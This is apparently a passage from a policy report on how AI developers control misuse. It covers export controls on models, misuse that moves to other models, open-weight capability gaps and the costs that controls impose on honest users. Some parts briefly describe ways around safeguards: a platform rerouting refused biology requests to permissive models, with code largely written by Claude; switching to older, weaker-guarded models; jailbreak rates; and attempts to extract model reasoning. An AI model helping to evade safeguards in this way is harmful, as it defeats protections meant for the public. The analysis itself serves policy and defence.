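Opponents worry about security and sales. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that location features would create new vulnerabilities in the chips and the systems that rely on them. Nvidia says it wants no backdoors, kill switches or spyware in its products. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text forbids these features. But the clause it quotes is weaker than a ban, because it only prevents the law from being read as requiring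 a mechanism, such as a kill switch, that could hinder the chip. The clause also doesn't address the concern about vulnerabilities, because location software can have flaws even if it can't turn anything off.

*Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that some industry groups expect the tracking requirement to put off foreign customers, while companies backing the bill strongly disagree. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that it would increase sales. Without a way to check where chips are, BIS has to choose between refusing exports to whole regions and accepting that many chips will be diverted. A data centre in Malaysia is a safer customer if it can prove it still has its chips.

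The government has already moved towards broad restrictions. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Commerce will require licences for advanced chips sent to five countries, with an exception tied to US headquarters. The licensing requirement will delay honest buyers in those countries as well as smugglers. Some honest buyers may switch to Chinese chips, a form of adverse selection that a reliable location check could reduce.

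### When Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter applying export controls to access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic would need a licence before giving access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The company had no good way to separate the people the order covered from everyone else.

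The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* reports that, according to Anthropic, officials were concerned about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reported that other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand. Kessler told Congress that no such review was necessary.

The order left Americans free to use both models, even if they worked abroad, but a French engineer working in Texas counted as foreign. An account's payment card or network address gives some indication of where a user is, but doesn't show nationality. Anthropic reportedly couldn't verify all its users at once, so it withdrew the models from everybody.

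Anthropic also had a strong incentive to be cautious. If officials had treated each foreign user as a separate violation, missing 1,000 of them could have meant $374 million in fines at the maximum civil penalty Peters gives. Companies with large assets and a public reputation are easy to deter, and the threat of fines kept Anthropic from serving people the rule allowed it to serve. A company without assets or a reputation to protect might have just added a box asking users to confirm that they were American.

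Suppose the models had 1 million users, of whom 600,000 were foreign and 100 were trying to get around the safeguards. If Anthropic could precisely enforce an order to exclude foreign users, it would remove only those 600,000. Without a way to tell which users were foreign, it would also remove the other 400,000, whom nobody meant to exclude.

Even precise enforcement might have addressed the stated concern poorly. If 60 of the 100 attackers were foreign, the order would exclude about 10,000 honest users for each attacker it excluded, and the other 40 attackers would keep their access. Excluding everyone would produce the same ratio. A rule based on nationality makes sense only if attackers are more common among foreign users or foreign attackers are more dangerous, and officials may have had evidence of this that they didn't publish.

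Before lifting the order, Commerce allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, which regained access first because both sides could identify them. DW reported that OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners in the same period, at the government's request.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the restrictions on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reported that the company had added more safeguards. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

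If the problem was that people could bypass the safeguards, better safeguards addressed it directly, without requiring users to show identification. Identity checks like those Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed since July would help more with an order that actually depended on who the user was.

The withdrawal hurt honest customers, but it wasn't in itself adverse selection, because it removed honest and malicious customers alike. The share of malicious customers would have risen only if honest ones were less likely to come back.

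### Where the comparison with chips breaks down

AI chips such as the H100 are physical objects with serial numbers, and smugglers can't make more of them. If a seller ships 2,000 and can account for only 1,500, then 500 are missing. Nobody can count user accounts this way, because banned users can open new ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can't switch off a chip that has been diverted to Shenzhen, and the chip may run for years, so nearly all the value of a chip control comes from what happens before the sale. An AI developer can also act after the sale, because it can close a customer's account within seconds. It loses this ability if it releases the model's weights, which are even harder to control than chips because anyone can copy them.

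BIS physically checks less than 1% of exported items and usually learns nothing about how buyers use them. A developer's servers, by contrast, process every request, so the developer could be much more likely to notice a violation, at least where customers let it keep records. The smuggling estimates therefore give reason to doubt promises from anonymous buyers, but they are weak evidence about how well a developer can detect misuse.

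Finally, smuggling depends on what buyers can get legally. Legis1 reports that a House hearing in July 2026 brought the first official confirmation that Nvidia's H200 chips were shipping to China. Each legal sale gives a buyer less reason to pay a smuggler, so smuggling could fall without better enforcement. A company that is short of chips can also save on research by distilling a stronger model, and then an AI developer has to detect the problem in its account logs, rather than BIS in customs records.

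## Measuring displaced misuse and the cost to compliant users

Chip controls can push a company towards distillation, and an AI developer's own controls can have a similar side effect. A user who loses an account or gets a refusal may take the work to another account, model or method. Counting bans or refusals doesn't measure how often this happens or how much the controls hinder people who were already obeying the rules.

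### The net effect of a control

A control's net effect, N, is

N = P − D − L

where P is the harm it prevents on the developer's own service, D is the harm that the same users go on to cause elsewhere, and L is what legitimate users lose. The fraud ring in the earlier example could make $50,000 with one developer's model, or $20,000 with a weaker model if the first developer blocked it. If victims lose as much as the ring gains, P is $50,000 and D is $20,000. The block is then worth having only if it costs honest users less than $30,000 for each ring it turns away. A developer that looked only at its own records would put that limit at $50,000.

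D can even exceed P. Someone who moves from a monitored service to a model on their own computer may do more harm than before, because nobody can suspend them.

L includes the time and work that honest users lose to mistaken refusals, wrongful suspensions and identity checks. Most of this loss may fall on users who stay. Suppose a control costs each honest user who stays $30. A user who leaves loses less than that, because they would have stayed if their best alternative were more than $30 worse. If 900 users stay and 100 leave for an alternative that is $10 worse, the stayers lose $27,000 in total and the leavers lose $1,000. The developer has a financial reason to pay more attention to the leavers, because it loses their fees.

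A developer can estimate L fairly well by introducing a control for a random half of its accounts, then comparing how much work each half completes and how many of its customers cancel. But the same experiment could badly overstate P. Suppose each half starts with 50 fraudsters, and 20 of those facing the control open new accounts in the other half. The developer would count 30 fraudsters with the control and 70 without it, even though all 100 were still committing fraud.

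### Two cases of misuse that moved

The operator of the virology platform behind the chikungunya grant application had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. If Anthropic had checked only its own refusals, its block on the application would have looked like a complete success.

The operator regained access within days of the ban and then changed the service so that sensitive biology requests went straight to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results. Anthropic infers from those results that the work had gone beyond a funding proposal.

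P in this case is the dangerous help that Claude withheld, and D is whatever help the other models gave. Anthropic can't observe D directly. If the other models were just as good at virology, the block achieved almost nothing beyond some delay. If they were much worse, most of the block's benefit remained. Either way, Anthropic would have seen fewer dangerous biology requests after the operator changed the service, and could have mistaken the drop for deterrence if it hadn't investigated. It shared its findings with the other affected laboratories so they could try to reduce D.

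Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, changed models for a similar reason. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, it wanted a leading American model's solutions to hacking exercises as training material. It first tried Claude Fable, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. According to Anthropic, Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American laboratory's top model, specifically because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. They used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

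Some of the displaced misuse therefore stayed on Anthropic's models. A developer that protects its newest model more heavily than its older ones should expect some malicious users to switch to the older ones. It can see this happen and strengthen the older models' safeguards, although honest users would then get more refusals too. It can't do this when malicious users move to a competitor.

It is unclear how much the switch hurt Zhipu. The company had to settle for its second choice, which suggests that Fable's safeguards had some value, but it still released a model with strong hacking abilities. Nobody outside Zhipu knows how good GLM-5.3 would have been with Fable's answers, or without any distillation.

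A control can also come too late for displacement to matter. In another of Anthropic's cases, a consultant who probably worked with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic's ban ended the engineering help, but the finished system ran on local models, so the intelligence service could keep using what Claude had already built.

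Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they are poor evidence of how often misuse moves elsewhere. Criminologists have studied displacement more systematically.

### How often crime moves

In a 2009 article, *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder or riskier in a particular setting, for example with cameras or better street lighting. They found displacement in 26% of the 574 observations that could reveal it. In 27% they found the opposite, a "diffusion of benefits" in which crime also fell outside the project's intended reach. In the 13 evaluations with enough data to compare the amounts, the displaced crime tended to be smaller than the reduction.

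Displacement is common but far from universal, so a developer shouldn't assume that everyone it blocks will continue the misuse elsewhere. Some offenders give up because the next opportunity is less convenient. Others don't know exactly where a control applies, so they become cautious in places it doesn't cover.

Misuse of AI may move more easily than street crime. A burglar has to travel to an unfamiliar area, while someone with software that supports several models can switch in seconds. Researchers also tend to look for displaced crime nearby, so they can miss crime that has moved further or changed form. This is a bigger problem for AI, because misuse could move to a server in any country. But careless users who drop an idea after a refusal have no reason to switch models, so displacement is probably most common among the fraud rings and state-backed organisations that have the strongest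 reasons to persist.

Bowers and Shane Johnson had earlier devised a way to measure displacement, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Let A be the amount of crime where the control applies, B the amount in a place it might move to, and C the amount in a comparison area that the control doesn't affect. With 0 for before and 1 for after,

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

Dividing by C removes trends that affect every area. Suppose a developer adds a fraud block to its newest model. Attempted frauds on that model (A) fall from 100 a week to 40, while attempts on its older model (B) rise from 50 to 74. Another kind of misuse that the block doesn't affect (C) stays at 200. B/C rises by 0.12 and A/C falls by 0.30, so the quotient is 0.12 / −0.30, or −0.4. The increase on the older model equals 40% of the reduction on the newest one. When A has fallen, a quotient below −1 means B rose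 by more than A fell, and a positive quotient means B fell too.

A developer could calculate this for its own models, and several developers could pool their counts to calculate it across all of theirs. They would still have no figure for misuse of open-weight models that people run privately.

### How far open-weight models trail

Someone who gets a refusal from a closed model can often download an open-weight one instead. The benefit of a block therefore depends on how much worse the best open-weight model is. Several groups have estimated this gap by measuring how long ago the best closed models reached the open-weight model's level.

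In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Zhipu's GLM-5.2, a model from June 2026. It used 70 short tasks and simulated company networks, where the model had to carry out a long attack by itself. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the same model. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looked at its successor, GLM-5.3. For general ability, Epoch AI calculated the average gap between open-weight models and the frontier for 2026, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December.

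| Measured by | Model and ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, general ability | 4 months on average |
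| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and closed models in hacking through most of 2025, so open-weight models seem to have caught up somewhat. But the figures depend on the date as well as the test. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day for each day without a better open-weight model. The comparisons also use closed models that the public can buy, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

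None of the estimates covers biology separately, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking tests to other abilities. Its simulated networks also lacked active defenders, which makes them easier to attack than a well-protected company's network.

A gap of a few months means P won't last. Suppose a block on hacking requests prevents $1 million of harm a month and costs honest users $300,000. Its net benefit is $700,000 a month while attackers have no good substitute. Six months later, an equally capable open-weight model appears, and attackers use it to do 80% of the harm that the block had prevented. D is now $800,000, so the block does $100,000 more harm than good each month. The developer should then loosen it, or at least offer verified access to more people.

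Delaying attackers' access can have lasting value, however. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Mythos Preview model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Any flaw they fixed during the delay stays fixed after attackers get a similar model.

Attackers who switch to an open-weight model may find it easier to misuse. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with safeguards. A security consultant quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026)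 said hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them.

Switching can also save money. A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on unpatched versions for roughly $1,000 each.

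These tests measure what attackers could do. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights were released, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It is a fair challenge to Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Zhipu. But a month is a short time, and investigators may have no way to tell which model an attacker ran privately. The lack of publicly attributed attacks is better evidence against an immediate catastrophe than against a gradual increase in ordinary crime.

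Honest users can switch to open-weight models too. Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A penetration tester whom Claude refuses may do nearly as well with GLM-5.3 and so lose little from the refusal. A good alternative therefore lowers L, raises D, and makes adverse selection more likely.

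### What copy protection cost paying customers

Record companies used to sell music downloads with digital rights management (DRM), software that limited how buyers could copy and play the files. In a 2011 article, *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management*, Dinah Vernik, Devavrat Purohit and Preyas Desai point out that the restrictions burdened only people who paid, because pirated copies didn't have them.

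In their economic model, listeners can buy a CD, buy a download or pirate the music. CDs have no DRM, so removing it from downloads makes the two products closer substitutes. The sellers then compete harder and lower their prices, and some people who would have pirated the music buy it instead. Removing DRM can therefore reduce piracy, but it can also reduce the record company's profits.

This theoretical result depends on how the market works, but the first step of the argument applies to any control that malicious users can avoid and honest ones can't. AI classifiers only partly fit that description. They restrict an intruder who stays on the service as much as they restrict an honest tester, whereas DRM did nothing to someone with a pirated file. The comparison with DRM gets closer as open-weight models improve, because a model without working safeguards is equivalent to the pirated file.

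Like a pirate service, the virology platform also tried to give customers a better experience. Its developers described academic researchers as sensitive to Claude's refusals and built the fallback for that reason. Fewer unnecessary refusals might reduce demand for such platforms, as removing DRM can reduce demand for piracy. That probably wouldn't have been enough here, because the researchers were in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

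### Comparing compliance costs with the money recovered

Anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments, are one of the largest existing systems of verification and detection. *Anti-money laundering*, a 2020 article by Ronald Pol, estimates that authorities recover around $3 billion of the about $3 trillion that criminals generate each year, or 0.1%. It estimates that compliance costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion, or over $100 for every dollar that authorities recover. Businesses presumably pass much of this on to honest customers.

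This striking ratio relies on recovered money, which is a poor measure of what the rules achieve. A criminal who abandons a fraud because there is no safe way to bank the proceeds leaves nothing to recover. The rules also produce evidence that police can use to convict people without finding their money. And the totals for criminal income and compliance costs are rough estimates, because both are hard to observe.

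A better test would compare the $300 billion with the crime that the rules prevent. If a dollar of criminal income does a dollar of harm, the rules would have to prevent about $300 billion of it a year, a tenth of Pol's $3 trillion, to cover their cost. We can't tell from Pol's figures whether they do. But the amounts recovered are far below the cost, which suggests that anyone who defends the rules needs evidence of deterrence.

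AI developers' ban totals have the same limitation. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. Like the $3 billion, that figure is a measure of enforcement, and it doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented or how many of the banned users came back.

### Researchers who test for safety

People who test a model for flaws have to ask for things it shouldn't provide, so they can easily break a usage policy. In the 2024 paper *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues argue that developers' terms and enforcement discourage good-faith safety research, because researchers fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. The paper is also the source of the earlier finding that none of seven major developers gave researchers a comprehensive exemption.

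Longpre and colleagues propose two protections for researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps by letting universities or other independent bodies vouch for them. Researchers need both because a developer that promised not to sue could still cut off their access to the model.

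Klyman, one of Longpre's co-authors, reached a similar conclusion in the survey of usage policies, warning that scrupulous enforcement can obstruct researchers and limit beneficial uses. Neither paper estimates how much research AI developers have prevented. Such an estimate would be difficult because people who are afraid to start a project rarely leave a record of it.

Developers have since made some concessions. OpenAI extended its legal safe harbour to cover some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible ways around Fable 5's cyber safeguards. The verification programmes can also give approved security testers wider access. But these arrangements are narrower than the proposal. A cybersecurity programme is of little use, for instance, to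 a sociologist testing whether a model gives racist advice on housing.

Discouraging a researcher mostly harms other people. Suppose a suspension costs a researcher $500 in lost time and stops them from reporting a flaw that attackers later use to do $200,000 of harm. L should include both amounts, or the developer will badly underestimate the harm its enforcement causes.

### When a worse mix of users means more harm

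Suppose a service has 10,000 legitimate users and 100 malicious ones. The developer introduces a burdensome check that drives out 20% of the legitimate users and 5% of the malicious ones.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Malicious users | 100 | 95 |
| Malicious share | 0.99% | 1.17% |

This is adverse selection in the strict sense. The malicious share rises whenever legitimate users leave at a higher rate than malicious ones. But a higher share does not itself make fraud victims worse off, and the service now has five fewer malicious users. If the other 95 behave as before, total harm falls by 5%.

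The mix also isn't enough to tell whether the control was worthwhile. Suppose each malicious user does $10,000 of harm a year, and 40% of any harm the developer prevents reappears elsewhere. The 2,000 legitimate users who leave lose $10 each, and the 8,000 who stay lose $15 each. The table compares a check that only drives people away with one that also halves the harm done by the malicious users who stay.

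| | Only drives users away | Also halves remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented on the service (P) | $50,000 | $525,000 |
| Harm moved elsewhere (D) | $20,000 | $210,000 |
| Loss to legitimate users (L) | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Net effect (N) | −$110,000 | +$175,000 |

Both checks leave the same mix of users, but only the second is worth having. It would stop being worthwhile if more than about 73% of the harm it prevented moved elsewhere.

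A worse mix increases total harm if it causes each of the 95 remaining malicious users to do more than about 5.3% more harm, which outweighs the departure of the other five. This could happen if the developer pays its investigators out of customers' fees. With a fifth fewer customers, it might employ a fifth fewer investigators, so that a malicious account stays open for 12.5 days instead of 10. If harm is proportional to the time an account stays open, each malicious user does 25% more harm, and the total rises by about 19%.

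The mix of honest and malicious users also matters if the developer has to compensate victims. At $10,000 for each malicious user, compensation costs an average of $99 per user before the check and $117 after it. If the developer raises its prices to cover the difference, more honest users may leave, as in Akerlof's example of health insurance.

The new mix helps slightly in one respect. The detector from the earlier example catches 90% of malicious accounts and flags 0.1% of innocent ones. Because there are now fewer innocent accounts to flag by mistake, the share of flags that are correct rises from 90% to about 91%.

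Who leaves can matter more than any of this. Suppose the 2,000 include 20 security specialists who used the model to protect their employers, each preventing $10,000 of harm a year. Without the model, their employers suffer an extra $200,000 of harm a year, four times the harm prevented when five malicious users leave. If the specialists can do the same work with an open-weight model, most of that harm never happens, so a developer has good reason to ask departing customers what they plan to use instead.

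## Choosing a control for a given rule

A developer needs five facts to choose a control, including what its departing customers will use instead. It helps to establish these facts in a fixed order, because an early answer can rule out some controls before the developer estimates their costs.

### Five questions in order

1. Can the service see the violation? If the rule depends on something that happens after the model answers, such as whether a doctor checked a diagnosis, no classifier can enforce it. The developer needs a contract term, preferably with a right to inspect the customer's records.
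2. Can anyone make the violator pay? A known firm with assets, or with an account it can't easily replace, may obey a clause if there is some chance of detection. An anonymous fraud ring won't, so the developer needs a control that works without a penalty.
3. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it? Detection may be enough for spam, because the messages sent before a suspension do little damage. It isn't enough for a weapon design, because nobody can take the answer back.
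4. Do legitimate users send the same requests? If hardly any do, the developer can block the requests for everyone. If many do, it should ask for evidence about the user and unlock the capability for people who can provide it.
5. What alternative does a blocked user have? If another model is nearly as good, a block prevents little harm and the developer shouldn't make honest users pay much for it.

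Most of this order comes from the economics of law. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, compares preventing an act, punishing the act, and punishing only the harm that results. A town can fence off its reservoir or post guards to catch polluters. The fence is better if polluters are hard to catch or can't pay a fine, and it may also be cheaper. But putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would be far too expensive, so the law punishes bad drivers instead. Prevention also requires the authority to know in advance which acts are dangerous. When people know much more about their own acts than the authority does, the authority may do better to wait until they do something that reveals the danger.

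*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) identifies four factors in the choice between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and administrative costs. The list omits the violator's alternatives, which matter more for AI than for pollution because a user blocked by one AI service can switch to another in seconds, much faster than a polluter fenced out of one reservoir can find another.

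An early penalty may deter even a violator with few assets. In Shavell's example, an act gains someone $50 and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A penalty imposed only after harm occurs deters only people with at least $500 to lose, while a penalty that always follows the act deters anyone with at least $50 to lose. A developer that reliably suspends accounts for attempted violations can therefore deter some users whom a lawsuit would not.

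Whether a company can pay for a violation also depends on how severe the harm is. A company worth $1 billion can pay for most violations of a usage policy, but it is judgment-proof against a disaster that costs $100 billion.

### A worked comparison

In an illustrative case, legitimate use of a capability is worth $10 million a year, and uncontrolled misuse would do H million dollars of harm a year. Each control prevents only part of this harm and has a fixed cost, which consists of the developer's spending and what legitimate users lose.

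| Control | Remaining harm | Fixed cost ($ millions) | Total when H is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | H | 0 | 10 |
| Contract terms | 0.8H | 0.02 | 8.02 |
| Detection | 0.6H | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Verified access | 0.25H | 1.3 | 3.8 |
| Blocking for everyone | 0.2H | 3 | 5 |

A stricter control becomes worthwhile when the extra harm it prevents equals its extra fixed cost:

- Contract terms become cheaper than no rule when 0.2H = 0.02, so H is 0.1.
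- Detection becomes cheaper than contract terms when 0.2H = 0.18, so H is 0.9.
- Verified access becomes cheaper than detection when 0.35H = 1.1, so H is about 3.1.
- Blocking becomes cheaper than verified access when 0.05H = 1.7, so H is 34.

Blocking needs such a high H because it prevents only another 5% of the harm and costs $1.7 million more.

The developer could also withdraw the capability, at a cost of $10 million in lost legitimate use. If that ended the misuse, withdrawal would be cheaper than blocking once H passed 35. Blocking for everyone would then be the best choice only when H is between 34 and 35.

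Nobody will know H exactly, but every total increases linearly with H, so a risk-neutral developer can use its expected value. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $50 billion disaster gives an H of 50, as would 50,000 frauds a year of $1,000 each. A developer that particularly fears a disaster might choose a stricter control for the disaster risk.

Displacement can change which control is cheapest. Suppose half of the harm that blocking prevents reappears elsewhere. Blocking then leaves 0.6H, the same as detection, but has 15 times the fixed cost, so it is never the cheapest. But an intruder who fails an identity check or whose account the developer suspends can also go elsewhere. The table, which omits withdrawal, shows what happens when displacement weakens more of the controls.

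| Controls whose effect is halved | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| None | Changes at H of 0.1, 0.9, 3.1 and 34 |
| Blocking | Verified access whenever H is above 3.1 |
| Blocking and verified access | Detection whenever H is above 0.9 |
| All four | Changes at H of 0.2, 1.8, 6.3 and 68 |

Halving the effect of every control is the same as halving H, so each threshold doubles. The developer therefore needs to know how much misuse the controls displace overall and which controls displace the most.

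A more precise classifier would favour blocking. If it cut blocking's fixed cost from $3 million to $1 million, with no displacement, blocking would be cheaper than verified access at every H and cheaper than detection when H is above 2.

### Answers for five rules

| Rule | Can the service see a violation? | Can the violator pay? | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Same requests from legitimate users? | Alternative if blocked |
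|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human review of medical advice | Rarely | Usually, if it is a business | Not always | Yes | Another model |
| Ban on distillation | Mainly across many accounts | Rarely, if abroad | No, once copied | Yes | Another developer's model or bought transcripts |
| Ban on unauthorised intrusion | Partly, but not the missing permission | Rarely | Not if data is stolen | Yes | Older or open-weight models |
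| Ban on dangerous biology | Often, but not the purpose | Not for a catastrophe | No | Some | Usually weaker models |
| Limits on open-weight models | No | Only known firms | Nobody can recall the weights | Yes | Another open-weight model |

### Human review of medical advice

The main control has to be a contract term, because the service can detect a draft diagnosis but not whether a doctor has checked it. Anthropic's rule applies when someone uses Claude to diagnose a condition, adjust a dose or interpret an individual's test results. It exempts general education and explanations of a diagnosis that a qualified person has already given. OpenAI forbids customers to offer others tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

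A clinic or software firm with assets has reason to obey these clauses, and some likely violations are visible in public. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, collected listings for 6,233 user-built medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store. They had an AI model compare 1,500 of the listings with OpenAI's policies on health consultations, scams, privacy and illicit activities. The model flagged 49.8% of those listings, and human reviewers who checked a sample agreed with about nine in ten of its judgments.

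The flags came from the chatbots' names, descriptions and suggested opening questions, which show what a chatbot offers to do but not whether a clinician reviews its advice. Still, OpenAI could scan the same listings and ask the flagged developers who their clinician is. It could start with the most popular chatbots, since Ogundoyin and colleagues flagged 54.3% of the top 1,000 but only 33.6% of the least used group. Customers are unlikely to identify the violations for OpenAI, since their reviews had almost no correlation with the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

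Even a business that obeys the clause may get little protection from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, so these figures may not apply to a working clinic. But *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors using a language model also deferred to it when it was wrong. A developer with audit rights could ask how often reviewers change a draft, since someone who has approved 10,000 in a row probably isn't reviewing them.

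The rule also fits poorly when people at home ask Claude about their own symptoms, because no business is involved that could appoint the reviewer. Still, in an article on chatbots' medical answers carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic cited the rule and said that Claude is trained to acknowledge its limits when people ask medical questions.

OpenAI's clause restricts what customers build but not OpenAI's own products. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, describes ChatGPT Health, which invites users to upload medical records for personalised recommendations. It cites a study using 60 clinician-written cases that found significant limitations in how the product directed patients with acute problems to the right level of care. Only OpenAI's own testing and design, or outside regulation, can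 address those limitations.

### Bans on distillation

Detection across linked accounts is the main control for distillation, because engineers send the same requests in their ordinary work. Anthropic attributes more than 400,000 requests over 20 days to the Chinese company Xiaomi, spread across more than 1,500 accounts, or about 13 requests per account per day. Zhipu's campaign averaged about 280 exchanges per account per day over ten days in June. A volume limit might have caught Zhipu's accounts, but almost any limit low enough to catch Xiaomi's would have been too strict for honest engineers.

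Detection comes too late for exchanges a rival has already saved, so Anthropic also tries to make each exchange less useful for training. Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which gives a rival less to copy. A rival therefore gains less from breaking the rules, even if Anthropic never identifies it, although honest users also see less of the reasoning. However, one laboratory tested more than 12,000 requests designed to extract Claude's reasoning, and although the vast majority failed, it used what it learned from the successful ones in a larger campaign.

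The contract mainly helps firms that want to comply. OpenAI's November revision forbids customers from using its models to score, rank or correct training material for a competing model, even on another company's behalf, but allows evaluation and benchmarking. A start-up that uses a model to grade its own chatbot's answers can now see that whether this is allowed depends on what the grades are for.

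Bought transcripts, like those Anthropic accuses SenseTime of using, are still not covered, because the buyer may have no account to suspend. Anthropic could act against the seller if it found one, but the buyer would still have the copies.

### Unauthorised intrusion

The best main control for intrusion is verified access, with blocks for everyone else and monitoring of approved users. Blocking alone would stop legitimate testers too, and detection alone may be too slow. Anthropic reports that in one of the ShinyHunters cases, an attacker went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another attack went from first access to bulk data theft within hours.

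Some evidence suggests that strong default safeguards help. In the cases it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models but none on Fable or Mythos. However, Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three of those nine months, and Mythos was never open to everyone. Attackers may also have avoided the new models because the older ones were good enough.

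Those older models are the largest gap that Anthropic can close itself. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used Claude while targeting more than 20 organisations, including government ministries and drone manufacturers. The other gaps are stolen keys, dishonest professionals and open-weight models, and the developer can do little about open-weight models.

### Dangerous biology

The main control for the most dangerous biology should be to block requests from everyone except verified researchers. No user could pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a developer that waits for proof of harm would act too late to prevent it. The chikungunya case offers some support for this approach, since Anthropic's evidence indicated that its classifier had blocked every exchange associated with the grant requests before its investigators knew who was behind them.

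The answer can change with each model. Anthropic gave its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, lighter safeguards because its tests showed they were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. It no longer has the same assurance about its current models, so H has risen even if the number of dangerous users hasn't.

The contract covers more than the classifier does, but it's unclear exactly what it forbids. The weapons section of Anthropic's policy forbids modifying biological agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as virulence, and weakening a virus for a vaccine also adjusts its virulence. The section's heading suggests that Anthropic doesn't mean to ban such work, and Anthropic's classifiers allowed the orthopoxvirus application, which had a similar aim. A cautious vaccine laboratory might still want written confirmation.

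The classifiers focus on known weapons, so novel toxins remain largely unaddressed. The risk from a credentialed researcher whose institution has a hidden purpose is also largely unaddressed. Data retention and checks on the institution would help with both, but neither reveals what someone will do with the results.

### Limits on open-weight models

The main control on an open-weight model is what its developer does before releasing it. The developer can remove dangerous training data, test what the model can still do, or keep the weights and offer the model only through its own servers. Removing data can reduce an ability without eliminating it, as Moonshot's cuts to Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data show. Keeping the weights preserves every other control, but it takes away what honest users value in an open model, including privacy and the freedom to modify it.

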